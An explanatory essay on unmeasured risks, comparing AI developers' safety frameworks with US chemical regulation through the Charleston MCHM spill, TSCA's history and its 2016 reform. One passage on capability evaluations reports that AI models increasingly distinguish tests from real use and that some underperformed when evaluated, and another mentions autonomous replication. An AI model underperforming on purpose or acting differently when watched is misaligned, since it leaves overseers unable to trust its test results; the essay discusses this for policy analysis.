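# What Happens to Risks Left Out of AI Oversight Because They Are Hard to Measure

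## What it means for a risk to be unmeasured

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which set out the severe risks they assess and what they will do about them. The strictest duties in these frameworks apply mainly to dangerous abilities that a developer can test for, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon. Risks that lack a good test carry weaker duties or none. Regulators of industrial chemicals have faced the same problem for fifty years. Thousands of substances are on sale with little or no data on their toxicity, and governments have tried several rules for making decisions without that data.

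In both fields, people have to make decisions whether or not they have the evidence. Public health officials in Charleston, West Virginia, faced such a decision on 9 January 2014, when inspectors found chemicals leaking from a storage tank into the Elk River, a mile and a half upstream of the intake that supplied drinking water to about 300,000 people. Most of the liquid was crude MCHM, a coal-washing product named for its main ingredient, 4-methylcyclohexanemethanol. The water company told its customers not to use the water, and the state asked the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, to help judge the danger.

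Manuel (2014), in *Crisis and Emergency Risk Communication*, reports that the CDC found only one usable figure, on the manufacturer's safety data sheet: the LD50, the dose that kills half of the animals in a test. Staff scaled that figure to humans with standard assumptions, allowed for uncertainty, and concluded that people could drink water containing 1 part per million (ppm) of the chemical for a short time. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an advocacy group, says the CDC set this level late in the evening on the day of the leak, before the agency knew that the manufacturer, Eastman Chemical, held unpublished studies of its own. Federal scientists later obtained and reviewed those studies and kept the 1 ppm level. Richard Denison, a scientist at EDF, complained about the level early in the crisis that "we have no way of knowing whether or not it is safe".

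### Hazard, exposure and risk

A hazard is the harm something can do. Exposure is how much of that thing reaches people, how often, and for how long. Risk depends on both. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) defines it in *About Risk Assessment* as the chance of harmful effects resulting from exposure. Toxicologists look for one specific harm at a time, such as cancer, birth defects or low fetal weight, and call each one an endpoint.

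MCHM shows how much hazard and risk can differ. After the spill, the National Toxicology Program, a federal testing body, gave the chemical to pregnant rats and published its conclusions in *NTP Research Program on Chemicals Spilled into the Elk River* (2016). At doses of 200 and 400 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day, the fetuses weighed less than expected, and at 400 some had malformations. MCHM is therefore a hazard to fetal growth and development, at least in rats. But a person drinking water at the 1 ppm level would take in about 0.1 milligrams per kilogram per day, 1/2,000 of the lower dose. The programme concluded that exposure at or below 1 ppm was unlikely to harm anyone.

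A finding that a dose of a chemical is safe covers only the effects that were tested. The EPA's *Conducting a Human Health Risk Assessment* explains that toxicologists test for a limited number of effects because nobody can study every possible one. Assessors then take the effect that appears at the lowest dose and set the limit to prevent it, assuming that this will prevent all the others too. If an untested effect occurs at an even lower dose, the limit is too high, and nothing in the assessment file shows this.

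### How developers test an AI model

The nearest AI equivalent of the rat study is the capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do as evidence of how much harm it could cause. For biological weapons, evaluators may ask the model detailed questions about dangerous biology and compare its answers with those of experts. They may also run an uplift trial, which compares how well novices do with and without the model's help. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey of twelve companies' published frameworks, Anthropic used uplift trials on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and tested whether the model could automate parts of acquiring a pathogen.

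A result means little until somebody has decided what would count as alarming. Safety frameworks can define this with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. Nine of the twelve frameworks in the survey had such thresholds. One of OpenAI's was the ability to give a novice with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. Before deploying a model that crossed this threshold, OpenAI had to have safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk.

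A capability evaluation mostly provides evidence about hazard. Exposure depends on who can use the model, what they try to do with it and whether the safeguards hold. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that assessing this requires examining the model in real use. The evaluation can also mislead about the hazard itself. AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and in experiments some have underperformed when being evaluated, so a developer may run the right test and still miss a dangerous capability.

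### Untested, untestable and unsuspected risks

A data gap is a lack of the evidence needed to judge a particular harm. Gaps have different causes, so a remedy that closes one may not help with another.

A risk is untested when a suitable test exists and nobody has run it. Toxicologists have a standard study for harm before birth, in which they dose pregnant rats while the skeleton and organs of the fetus are growing fastest. Nobody had published such a study of MCHM before it got into Charleston's water. *Report of Expert Panel Review of Screening Levels for Exposure to Chemicals* (Dourson, Ezra and colleagues, 2014), from an independent panel that reviewed the evidence that spring, lists the study among the missing work. The National Toxicology Program took it on only after the CDC and a sister agency nominated the chemicals in July. Closing such a gap takes money, time and somebody with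 the duty to run the test or the power to order it.

Autonomous replication, the ability of an AI model to copy itself across servers and keep itself running, can also go unmeasured. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, some developers' frameworks provide for evaluating it and others leave it out. A developer that skips this evaluation could adopt it now, since its competitors already run it.

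A risk is untestable when no accepted test for it exists. A laboratory can nearly always measure something, but even a clear result may not settle the question officials have to answer. In the National Toxicology Program's studies, for example, the chemical MCHM at about 11 ppm changed how zebrafish moved in response to light, which may be a sign of nervous system damage. The programme warned that this did not establish a danger to people, whose bodies may handle the chemical differently. The example is imperfect because rats also showed probable neurological effects, though at doses more than a thousand times higher than exposure at the 1 ppm level.

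Developers mostly evaluate models one at a time, but Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, argues that a group of models, each below the threshold for catastrophic risk, might exceed it together. For instance, an attacker might combine several models that evaluators have each found safe. Kasirzadeh suggests building simulators of how models interact, but describes them as hypothetical and doubts that their results would carry over easily to the real world.

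Sometimes a risk is unmeasured because no one has set a threshold for it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces part of an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, which provided for a list of capabilities that "could pose serious risks" but for which the company could not yet define thresholds or the safeguards they should trigger. Anthropic promised to keep assessing these capabilities and to settle the thresholds in a later version. In such cases, ordering a company to run the test achieves nothing, because researchers must first invent a method and agree on what its results mean. Until they do, decisions have to rest on judgment, analogy with something better understood, or caution.

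An unsuspected risk is one that nobody thought to look for. The leaking tank in Charleston also held a second mixture, known as PPH. Employees of the company that owned the tank reportedly knew this, but the information did not come out for nearly two weeks, according to Manuel, and until then health officials had no reason to work out a safe level for PPH. The National Toxicology Program later tested a wide range of the tank's ingredients, including minor ones, and found that one of them caused mutations in bacteria, though MCHM, the main chemical, did not. The mutation-causing ingredient made up so little of the spill that it probably mattered little to anyone's health, but a study of MCHM alone would have missed it.

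Something similar happened with language models that developers had adjusted to sound warm and empathetic. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which such models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard benchmarks stayed close to those of more reliable models, so a developer relying on the benchmarks would have missed the problem. Broad screening, disclosure of what a product contains and monitoring after release can all reveal unsuspected risks, but none is guaranteed to do so. Bengio and colleagues caution that even when testers attack a model and find no fault, the risk may still be high.

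Risks move between these groups. Now that somebody has noticed the trouble with warm models, any developer can check for it. A new warm model sold without that check carries an untested risk.

### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof consists of two duties that people often confuse. The first is to produce evidence, which means paying for the study, running it and handing over the results. The second is to persuade the decision-maker, and whoever has this duty loses if the evidence falls short. A law can put both duties on the same party or split them. For example, a regulator might be able to order a company to study a chemical, but then have to show from the results that the chemical is dangerous. The company pays for the study, but the regulator loses if the results are ambiguous.

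Laws differ on both duties. Under the main US law on industrial chemicals, the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the EPA must make a finding about unreasonable risk before it can demand information on a chemical or regulate it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2021). The European Union's chemicals regulation, REACH, requires producers to register data before they sell a chemical.

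If the evidence is good, it may not matter much who had the burden of proof, because the evidence will support the same conclusion either way. If there is no evidence, the outcome depends entirely on the default rule, which is what the law or policy does when evidence is missing or inconclusive. For example, a chemical with no safety data stays on sale if the rule permits anything not shown to be harmful, but stays off the market if the rule bars anything not shown to be safe.

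Charleston had both kinds of rule within a week. On 13 January the water company began lifting its order in areas where samples tested below 1 ppm. On 15 January the state's Bureau for Public Health told pregnant women to keep drinking bottled water until the chemical was no longer detectable. No study of MCHM in developing animals or humans was available on either date. Officials applied a stricter default to pregnant women, and by Manuel's account the public found the change confusing and worrying.

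Defaults also sit inside the calculations, where they are easier to overlook. Dourson and colleagues started from the same study that the CDC had by then adopted, a four-week experiment in which rats showed no effect at 100 milligrams per kilogram per day. They first cut the figure to 72, because the rats had received the chemical only five days a week. Then they divided by 1,000: a factor of ten because people may be more sensitive than rats, another ten because some people are more sensitive than others, and a last ten because important studies were missing. That left about 0.07 milligrams per kilogram per day. Not knowing which stage of life was most vulnerable, they chose to protect the group that drinks the most for its weight, formula-fed infants, at 0.285 litres per kilogram per day. Finally they halved the result to leave room for exposure through the skin and lungs:

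0.07 ÷ 0.285 × 0.5 ≈ 0.12 milligrams per litre, or 120 parts per billion.

The CDC's level was 1,000 parts per billion, about eight times higher than the panel's. The panel considered the CDC's method traditional and its assumptions reasonable. The two groups did not disagree about what had happened to the rats, but they filled the gaps in the data differently. Health agencies have standing assumptions for filling such gaps. ATSDR, the US Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry, assumes humans are more sensitive than animals unless evidence shows otherwise, and the EPA may add a further safety factor when key toxicity data are missing.

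AI oversight also has both kinds of default. Bengio and colleagues record that in 2025 several developers released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. But AI governance more generally assumes that a deployment is valid until something goes wrong, according to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which compares it with aviation certification. Kasirzadeh proposes that developers consider the precautionary principle for the most capable systems, which would require anyone who wants to deploy one to show first that it is not harmful.

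### Two ways to be wrong

Anyone who decides without evidence can make two errors: restricting something harmless, or permitting something harmful. A little arithmetic shows how they trade off. Let p be the probability that the thing is harmful, H the loss from permitting it if it is, and C the loss from restricting it if it is not. Restriction has the lower expected loss when

p × H > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C ÷ (C + H).

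If permitting something harmful is as bad as restricting something harmless, restriction makes sense once harm is more likely than not. If it is 99 times as bad, a probability of harm just above 1% is enough. For an unmeasured risk, nobody has a good estimate of that probability, and often nobody has a good estimate of how bad the harm would be either. The decision then depends on the default rule. Changing the rule without gathering evidence makes one error less likely and the other more likely, whereas a good test can make both less likely.

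The two errors are not equally easy to see. A preliminary estimate put the cost of the spill to Charleston-area businesses at more than $61 million in the first month, much of it easily traced to closed businesses and undrinkable water. Harm to health was far harder to establish. Within two weeks, nearly 600 people went to emergency departments with symptoms they connected to the spill, and hospitals admitted 13. The State Health Officer suggested that flu or anxiety might have caused the symptoms. The head of the local health department publicly rejected that explanation, but neither had the data to settle the question. An analysis of birth certificates, summarised in the National Toxicology Program's *West Virginia Chemical Spill*, later found no meaningful difference in birthweight linked to the timing of the spill. The state published the analysis in June 2016, more than two years after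 pregnant women had to decide whether to drink the water.

In AI policy, Bengio and colleagues call the same choice an "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The dilemma is harder here than it was in Charleston because the best AI models improve markedly from month to month. The National Toxicology Program needed a year for its studies of MCHM, and the chemical did not change in that time. A year-long study of an AI model may well describe one that its developer has already replaced.

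## How missing data shielded older chemicals in the United States

About 62,000 industrial chemicals were already on the US market when the EPA began reviewing chemicals under TSCA in 1979. The law let them stay there, and nobody had to test them unless the EPA ordered it. This default in favour of continued sale lasted until Congress amended the law in 2016.

Congress had considered a stricter law. In *To Test or Not to Test*, Creager (2021) traces TSCA to a bill that a White House advisory council drafted in 1970. The draft would have required companies to show that a new chemical met the EPA's test standards before selling it, and would have let the EPA demand health data on older chemicals. Lawyers at the Commerce Department took out the premarket tests before the bill reached Congress. The Senate put them back, but the House left them out. A spokesman for the manufacturers warned senators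 that animal tests could delay a product by three or four years and cost $200,000. The bill stalled until 1975, when news broke that Kepone, a pesticide, had poisoned dozens of workers at the Virginia factory that made it. Industry representatives then worked out the details with Congress.

Bergeson, Campbell and Hutton's *TSCA—Chemical Testing Issues* quotes the final law's stated policy that manufacturers and processors should be responsible for developing safety data. But the law did not require them to test chemicals they were already selling.

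### Listing without review

The EPA first had to compile an inventory of chemicals. The agency's *New Chemicals and Existing Chemicals* explains that the law "grandfathered" industrial chemicals in commerce between 1975 and 1977, so they went onto the list without anyone considering whether they were hazardous.

Once a chemical was on the list, the EPA had to meet a higher standard to control it. The agency could restrict a new chemical if it *may* present an unreasonable risk, and could rely on data from chemicals with a similar structure. To restrict a listed chemical, it had to find that the chemical *will* present such a risk, which the EPA said required conclusive data on that particular chemical. The EPA acknowledged that it might therefore control a new chemical while leaving alone an older one that was equally or more toxic. It also worried that people would assume older chemicals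 were safe because they were not controlled.

### The evidence needed to get evidence

To require a test, the EPA had to find that existing data were too thin to judge the chemical's effects and that testing was necessary to fill the gap. It also had to find either that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies made it in substantial quantities and people or the environment were, or might be, substantially exposed to it. The agency then had to propose a regulation, take public comments and issue a final version. EPA officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that this took between 2 and 10 years (*Chemical Regulation*, 2005). GAO had earlier estimated that each rule cost the agency between $68,500 and $234,000.

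The EPA needed some evidence that a chemical was dangerous before it could require the tests that would show whether it was. The legal scholar Lyndon, quoted by Creager, called this a Catch-22, but slightly overstated the requirement by saying that the EPA had to prove harm was likely. In a 1988 case described by Bergeson and colleagues, an appeals court ruled that the EPA could require tests without showing that harm was more likely than not. It needed only a "more-than-theoretical" basis for thinking that people were exposed to the chemical and that it was toxic enough, at that exposure, to present an unreasonable risk.

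The exposure route required no evidence of toxicity. In 1993, after another court told it to explain what "substantial" meant, the EPA set the threshold at production of at least a million pounds a year, plus either a large release to the environment or the exposure of 1,000 workers, 10,000 consumers or 100,000 members of the general public. But the agency rarely knew how many people were exposed to a chemical, in what way or for how long, and it lacked the equipment and staff to measure this for thousands of substances. Chemicals made in smaller amounts could not qualify by this route, so for those the EPA needed some sign of toxicity.

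Companies had to tell the EPA immediately if they obtained information suggesting that a chemical posed a substantial risk. But they had no general duty to look for such information, or to hand over results showing that a chemical was harmless. The EPA usually had to issue a separate regulation to demand studies that a company already held, and this could take months or years.

The EPA also negotiated testing agreements with companies. These were quicker than test rules because the agency did not have to prove risk or exposure first, and testing usually began within a year. But companies had to be willing to sign. By early 2005, according to Bergeson and colleagues, the EPA had issued test rules for about 120 chemicals and had agreements covering about 60 more. A 1991 proposal to test ten chemicals for effects on reproduction and development was still not final, and neither was a 1996 proposal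 covering 21 air pollutants. GAO reported that, of the original 62,000 chemicals, the EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 and had internally reviewed about 2%.

### Asbestos and the "least burdensome" test

Even with good evidence that a chemical was harmful, the EPA could restrict it only by showing that the risk was unreasonable given the chemical's benefits, the available substitutes and the cost to the economy. It then had to choose the "least burdensome" measure that gave adequate protection. If a company sued, a court had to strike the rule down unless "substantial evidence" supported it, a stricter test than courts normally apply to regulations.

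The EPA's effort to regulate asbestos, a fibrous mineral used in insulation, brakes, pipes and roofing, tested these requirements. The agency began work in 1979. A panel reviewed more than 100 studies, and the agency concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure. In 1989 it banned almost all asbestos products, in three stages. It estimated that the ban would cost $450 million to $800 million and save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted future benefits.

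Manufacturers sued, and a federal appeals court overturned the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (Fifth Circuit, 1991). The court did not dispute that asbestos was dangerous, but objected mainly that the EPA had compared only two situations, no further regulation under TSCA and no asbestos manufacturing. The five versions of the ban that the EPA considered differed only in their dates. Because the agency believed that no exposure was free of risk, it had not calculated how many lives warning labels or tighter workplace controls would save, or at what cost. The court replied that Congress had not asked for zero risk, and that the EPA should have started with the least burdensome option and compared the costs and benefits of each one before resorting to a ban.

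The court also faulted the EPA for refusing to assess the products that would replace asbestos. There was credible evidence that fitting asbestos-free replacement brakes to cars designed for asbestos ones could cause more deaths on the road. PVC pipe, the most likely substitute for asbestos pipe, was made using vinyl chloride, which the EPA accepted was a human carcinogen. The court did not expect the agency to test every substitute, but it did require the agency to consider a substitute's dangers once someone had produced credible evidence of them.

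By the EPA's own figures, banning asbestos pipe would cost $128 million to $227 million and save about three lives, or $43 million to $76 million per life. Banning asbestos shingles would cost at least $23 million and save a third of a life. The court remarked in a footnote that, over the same 13 years, swallowed toothpicks would kill more than twice as many people as the bans on pipe, shingles and roof coatings would save.

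But these were the least favourable parts of the rule. Based on the EPA's estimates, the whole ban would have cost about $2.2 million to $5.4 million per life saved. Brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the expected deaths, and the court said it would have been tempted to uphold that part of the ban if the manufacturers had disputed only the figures. The estimates left out every life saved after 2000, although asbestos diseases can take decades to appear. The EPA argued that these uncounted lives justified the expense, but the court refused to let the agency choose such a short period and then rely on the benefits it had not counted.

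The EPA had plenty of data on asbestos but lacked an analysis of substitutes and milder controls. Because the agency had to persuade the court, those gaps counted against the ban. Products still on sale in 1989 could stay on sale, but the judges allowed the EPA to ban products that had left the US market before it issued the rule, and uses that nobody had yet invented.

After the ruling, the EPA never again tried to prohibit a chemical under the original law, according to Rothschild (2024). GAO counted five chemicals or groups of chemicals already on the market that the agency had restricted under this part of TSCA since 1976. The EPA issued the last final rule in 1990, before the court's decision.

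### The industry's defence

Lawyers and trade groups for the chemical industry saw nothing wrong with the law. The Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Toxic Substances Control Act and the Chemicals Management Program at EPA* (2009) records an August 2006 hearing at which several witnesses defended it. William Rawson, a lawyer who had represented chemical companies for nearly two decades, argued that the standard for ordering a test was low and that courts had generally confirmed the EPA's broad power to order one. He blamed the delays on the agency, which had sometimes taken two years to answer companies that proposed a cheaper way to get the same data.

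Rawson read the asbestos ruling narrowly. He thought the EPA had lost because of flawed procedures and methods in that one case. For example, it had adopted a new way of estimating exposure after the hearings closed, so nobody could challenge it. This method raised the estimated number of lives saved by banning gaskets from about 7 to 32. Rawson said the courts would defer to the agency if it did its work properly next time.

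Michael Walls of the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association, objected to how critics counted chemicals, because the inventory is a historical list and many substances on it are no longer made. He estimated that about 9,000 were in commerce, leaving out polymers and anything made in quantities below 10,000 pounds a year. The EPA itself had once estimated that only 15,000 of some 70,000 listed chemicals were still in use. The correction is fair, but required testing was still rare. Even if all of the nearly 200 chemicals with required tests were among Walls's 9,000, they would make up only about 2% of them.

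The EPA's witness, James Gulliford, also defended the law. He said the power to restrict chemicals served as a backstop that helped the agency persuade companies to withdraw or change products voluntarily. Lynn Goldman, who had run the same EPA office in the 1990s, disagreed. She told the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works that the EPA's lawyers, scientists and economists all regarded the "least burdensome" requirement as too high a hurdle, which was why the agency had issued no restrictions since the ruling.

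The ruling partly supports Rawson, especially in its passage on brakes. But the EPA had already spent ten years on asbestos, and the court wanted it to estimate the costs of several more options for each product. The agency never made a second attempt, so nobody found out whether a better-prepared ban would have survived. Goldman's explanation fits what happened afterwards, whether or not the EPA's staff were right about their chances in court.

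### How much was unknown

The National Research Council's *Toxicity Testing* (1984) tried to measure the data gap. Its committees started with 65,725 listings of pesticides, cosmetic ingredients, drugs, food additives and industrial chemicals, and drew a random sample of 675. They then picked 100 at random from the sampled substances that had at least a minimum of toxicity information, and compiled a detailed file on each.

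The 100 substances included 40 industrial chemicals from the TSCA inventory, none of which had enough data for a complete assessment of health hazards. In the National Academies' *Summary and Conclusions* to the study, the committees estimated that complete assessments were possible for 18% of drugs and drug ingredients, 10% of pesticides and their ingredients, 5% of food additives and 2% of cosmetic ingredients. These percentages are rough because each group contained so few substances, but the order makes sense because drugs and pesticides had the longest history of compulsory testing. The committees also noted that substances people swallow or put on their skin tend to get more tests, so the law may not explain the whole difference.

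Researchers had most often skipped the long and difficult tests. Exposure was also poorly documented, and for 36 of the 100 substances the committees found no information they could use to estimate it. The committees drew no conclusions about how many of the substances were harmful.

In 1998 the EPA looked at the chemicals that companies made or imported in the largest amounts, more than a million pounds a year. There were 2,863 of these. For each one, the agency checked whether basic data were publicly available on six endpoints that governments had agreed were necessary for a first screening of a chemical's toxicity and its behaviour in the environment. GAO reports the results:

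| Basic data publicly available | Share of the 2,863 chemicals |
|---|---|
| All six endpoints | 7% |
| One to five endpoints | 50% |
| None | 43% |

EPA officials told GAO that they had even less information on chemicals made in smaller quantities.

Both surveys left out unpublished company data, so their results do not separate chemicals that nobody had tested from those whose makers had kept the results to themselves, as Eastman had with MCHM. Companies could also claim that information they gave the EPA was confidential. The EPA told GAO that it lacked the staff to challenge large numbers of these claims. It challenged about 14 a year, mostly over health and safety studies of chemicals in use, and the companies withdrew nearly all of the challenged claims. Because the EPA picked the claims it thought most doubtful, these cases do not show how common bad claims were.

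### What companies supplied voluntarily

Ordering tests on more than 2,000 high-volume chemicals would have taken the EPA a very long time, so in 1998 it instead launched the High Production Volume Challenge Program with industry and environmental groups. Companies volunteered to "sponsor" a chemical and supply a minimum set of data on it. They could gather existing studies, predict the chemical's properties with computer models, or run new tests.

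The programme produced far more data than three decades of test rules had. Gulliford told the 2006 Senate hearing that companies had submitted data on 97% of the high-volume chemicals, and that the EPA had put it online. Industry was extending the effort to another 500 chemicals. Walls said that companies had supplied summaries of more than 11,000 human health studies, and that much of this information was already in their files. Part of the gap that the EPA had found in 1998 therefore existed because companies had not shared results they already had.

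John Stephenson of GAO praised the programme but told the senators that it was too early to say how useful the data would be. The data were meant for a first screening and were not enough to determine a chemical's risk. More than 250 chemicals still had no data. The EPA could not easily compel the companies that had stayed out to supply data, because it still needed test rules to do so. It had proposed one for 37 high-volume chemicals in 2000, and more than four years later the rule was still not final. Even where the new data pointed to a problem, the agency would have to prove unreasonable risk before restricting the chemical.

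### Why a producer might prefer not to know

Creager argues that TSCA and the way officials carried it out helped produce the shortage of public data. Many of these chemicals were on sale before 1976, so the law cannot have caused the original gap, but it can help explain why the gap lasted, because it gave producers a reason not to collect the data.

An invented example shows how. Suppose that a product will earn its maker $60 million. A toxicity test costs $2 million, and there is a 20% chance of a bad result, which would cost the maker $50 million in lost earnings. If the law allows untested products to be sold, a maker that does not test earns the full $60 million. A maker that tests can expect to earn

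60 − 2 − (0.2 × 50) = $48 million.

Testing therefore costs $12 million on average, and a maker that cares only about profit will not do it. If the law bars untested products, the maker earns nothing unless it tests, and still earns $48 million if it does. It then has a reason to test, even though the test and its likely result are the same as before.

The test itself costs only $2 million of the $12 million. The other $10 million is the expected cost of learning something bad, so the maker would turn down even a free test. Lyndon wrote more generally in 1989 that "ignorance of toxicity may be an advantage to a product" (quoted in Creager).

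The threat of a test order would hardly have changed this calculation. If each of the 62,000 older chemicals had been equally likely to receive one, the chance would have been about 0.3% over 26 years. At $12 million per chemical, that is an expected cost of less than $40,000. Demand from customers for safer chemicals could make a difference, but with an 80% chance of a good result, a clean test would need to bring in an extra $15 million in sales before testing paid for itself.

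Companies also have other reasons to test, such as lawsuits, customer demands and concern for their own workers. Creager notes that by the 1970s many were already using quick laboratory tests for genetic damage, including one that used salmonella bacteria to screen chemicals for signs that they might cause cancer. For those companies, the incentive mainly discouraged publishing the results.

Barring untested products can also keep harmless ones off the market. If a harmless product will earn only $1.5 million, its maker will withdraw it rather than spend $2 million on a test. Similarly, EPA officials told GAO that companies often dropped new chemicals with uncertain markets when EPA asked for test data.

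## Judging new chemicals without tests, and the 2016 reform

Under TSCA, a company that wanted to make or import a chemical not on the EPA's inventory had to send the agency a premanufacture notice at least 90 days in advance. If the EPA raised no objection in that time, the company could start. The EPA then added the chemical to the inventory, and other companies could usually make it without telling the agency.

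The notice described how the company meant to use the chemical, how much it expected to make, and how much might reach people or the environment. The company also had to submit any toxicity data it had or could reasonably obtain, but it did not have to run tests. Denison, the EDF scientist who criticised the drinking-water level in Charleston, wrote before the 2016 reform that 67% of notices contained no test data, 85% contained no health data, and more than 95% contained no data on harm to wildlife. He was campaigning for a stricter law, but Marrapese, Watson and Amick (2026), in *What the “New TSCA” Has Accomplished*, agree that companies did not have to produce new health and safety data.

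The timing of companies' notices partly explains why the law required so little. Companies filed early, often before doing much testing, when a warning could still lead them to redesign the chemical. But the EPA usually reviewed each chemical only once, before anyone knew how widely people would use it.

### Predicting toxicity from structure

Most new chemicals had no test results, so the EPA compared their molecules with those of tested chemicals. It relied on structure-activity relationships, which are patterns linking a chemical's structure to its effects, and used mathematical models to turn some of these patterns into numerical estimates. Staff also grouped chemicals with similar structures and applied the results for tested members to untested ones, a method called read-across.

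Suppose laboratories have tested twenty related solvents on fish. Each time a solvent's solubility in fat relative to water rises tenfold, the lethal concentration falls tenfold. If one of these solvents kills fish at 50 milligrams per litre, an untested relative with ten times the relative solubility in fat should kill them at about 5. This assumes that the new solvent harms fish in the same way as its relatives. If it also reacts with the fish's gills, a much lower concentration could be deadly.

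In one error of this kind, the EPA's models predicted that dichloroacetyl chloride, which reacts readily with water, would be about a thousand times less toxic to aquatic animals than tests showed. Denison, who reports the case, says the models did not work for many major classes of chemicals, including reactive ones, highly fluorinated compounds, detergents and mixtures.

One bad prediction does not show how often the models failed, but the lack of any reliable model for many harms was a more serious weakness. The models were best at predicting whether a chemical would persist in the environment or build up in living things. Denison says validated models existed for cancers caused by genetic damage but for few other human health effects, and were especially scarce for long-term effects such as harm to reproduction and fetal development. Some of these long-term effects are also among the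 slowest and most expensive to test for.

In one case, the EPA reviewed a carbon nanotube, a microscopic tube of carbon atoms, with no test data from the maker and no good prediction of its effects. The agency said it could not determine the effects on human health, but it required one test and some modest limits on use and workplace exposure because there was evidence that certain other nanotubes act like asbestos. It also had no environmental data on this nanotube and little on any other, yet it expected no significant environmental effects and required nothing to address them. Denison objected that the EPA treated missing data as a reason for caution only when it already had some sign of harm.

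Industry was happier with the system. Bergeson and Engler, who advise chemical companies, write in *TSCA Chemical Safety* (2026) that most in the industry thought the reviews worked well and efficiently, and that Congress never meant to fix this part of the law.

### What the Lautenberg Act changed

By the 2010s, states had begun regulating chemicals themselves, and companies facing different rules in different states had their own reason to want a new federal law. Congress passed the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act with support from both parties, and President Obama signed it on 22 June 2016. The act limits the states' power to regulate a chemical differently once the EPA has acted on it.

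The Act requires the EPA to make a finding on every new chemical before production starts, and to publish its reasons. If the agency finds that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, the company can go ahead. If it finds a risk, or has too little information to judge, it must impose restrictions. The lack of data on the nanotube's environmental effects would now be grounds for restricting it. But the Act does not require a minimum set of tests for new chemicals, so a company can still submit a notice without any test results.

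For older chemicals, the Act lets the EPA order tests directly instead of writing a regulation each time. It also requires the agency to keep at least 20 chemicals under evaluation, at least half of them from a list of 90 priorities it published in 2014. According to Marrapese and colleagues, the EPA has seven years to take a chemical from selection to a final rule. If an evaluation finds an unreasonable risk, the agency must propose restrictions within one year and complete them within two.

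In the evaluation, the EPA must consider groups that are especially exposed or susceptible, and it cannot consider costs. It considers costs later, when it chooses the restrictions. Congress also removed the "least burdensome" requirement that had helped defeat the asbestos ban. The agency must now restrict a chemical to the extent necessary to remove the unreasonable risk.

| Decision | Before 2016 | Since 2016 |
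|---|---|---|
| New chemical with too little data | Production can start after 90 days unless the EPA objects | Production must wait for a finding, and the EPA must impose restrictions |
| Testing an older chemical | The EPA must write a regulation | The EPA can issue an order, but must explain why it needs the data |
| Older chemical that nobody has evaluated | Stays on sale | Stays on sale |
| Restricting an older chemical | The EPA must show an unreasonable risk, taking costs into account, and choose the least burdensome remedy | The EPA must show an unreasonable risk, leaving costs aside, and then remove it |

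The reform therefore moved much of the burden of proof for new chemicals to the companies that want to sell them. Makers of older chemicals now pay more of the cost of producing evidence, because the EPA can order them to run tests and they must share a fee of about $4.3 million for each evaluation it starts. But the EPA still has to persuade a court that an older chemical is dangerous, and the chemical can stay on sale in the meantime.

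### Slower reviews, more restrictions

The new default changed the results for new chemicals considerably. Bergeson and Engler compare the two periods:

| Premanufacture notices | Before the reform | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions per year | More than 700 | 185 (2017 to 2024) |
| Share of new chemicals restricted | About 24% | 85% |

A review now takes about 500 days on average, although the law allows 180. The EPA had a backlog of 571 submissions on 1 June 2026, down from 584 in January, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026). In the first half of the year the agency found only 13 new substances unlikely to present an unreasonable risk, and two of those were genetically modified microorganisms.

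Bergeson and Engler argue that companies now avoid launching new chemicals in the United States and prefer to start in Europe, even though European law requires tests up front. But if most notices still arrive without health data, a law that requires the EPA to restrict chemicals it cannot judge will produce many restrictions, so a high rate of restriction is not in itself a fault. Marrapese and colleagues count the regulation of most new chemicals among the reform's achievements.

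Bergeson and Engler's more serious criticism is that the EPA restricts every new chemical except those it considers low-hazard, however much data the company supplies. The EPA may restrict a chemical that has a full set of European test results because those results show some hazard, even if few people would be exposed to it. If they are right, the rule gives companies a weaker reason to test than it should. A company would gain from a test only if it expected the test to find almost no hazard. Otherwise, it would pay for the test and still face restrictions.

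### The record on older chemicals

The EPA made little use of its power to order tests until January 2021, when it ordered tests on nine chemicals. In June 2022 it began ordering tests on PFAS, a large family of long-lasting fluorinated chemicals. Some of these were highly fluorinated compounds, a kind that the structural models handled badly. Companies challenged several orders in court. Bergeson and Engler report that the companies largely won, and blame the EPA's haste in preparing the orders and its inexperience in running a testing programme.

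Beveridge & Diamond reported in mid-2026 that the EPA had issued no test orders since October 2024. The firm expected none for the next group of priority chemicals until companies had submitted the health and safety studies they already held. The EPA had required these studies for 16 chemicals, but in May 2026 it postponed the deadline by a year, to May 2027.

The EPA has evaluated chemicals faster than it did under the old law, but not nearly as fast as Congress required. Bergeson and Engler count 15 chemicals with final evaluations. Beveridge & Diamond list six more finished in December 2025 and one in May 2026, for a total of 22 in ten years. At that pace, evaluating the 90 chemicals on the 2014 list would take about 40 years, even if the agency evaluated no others.

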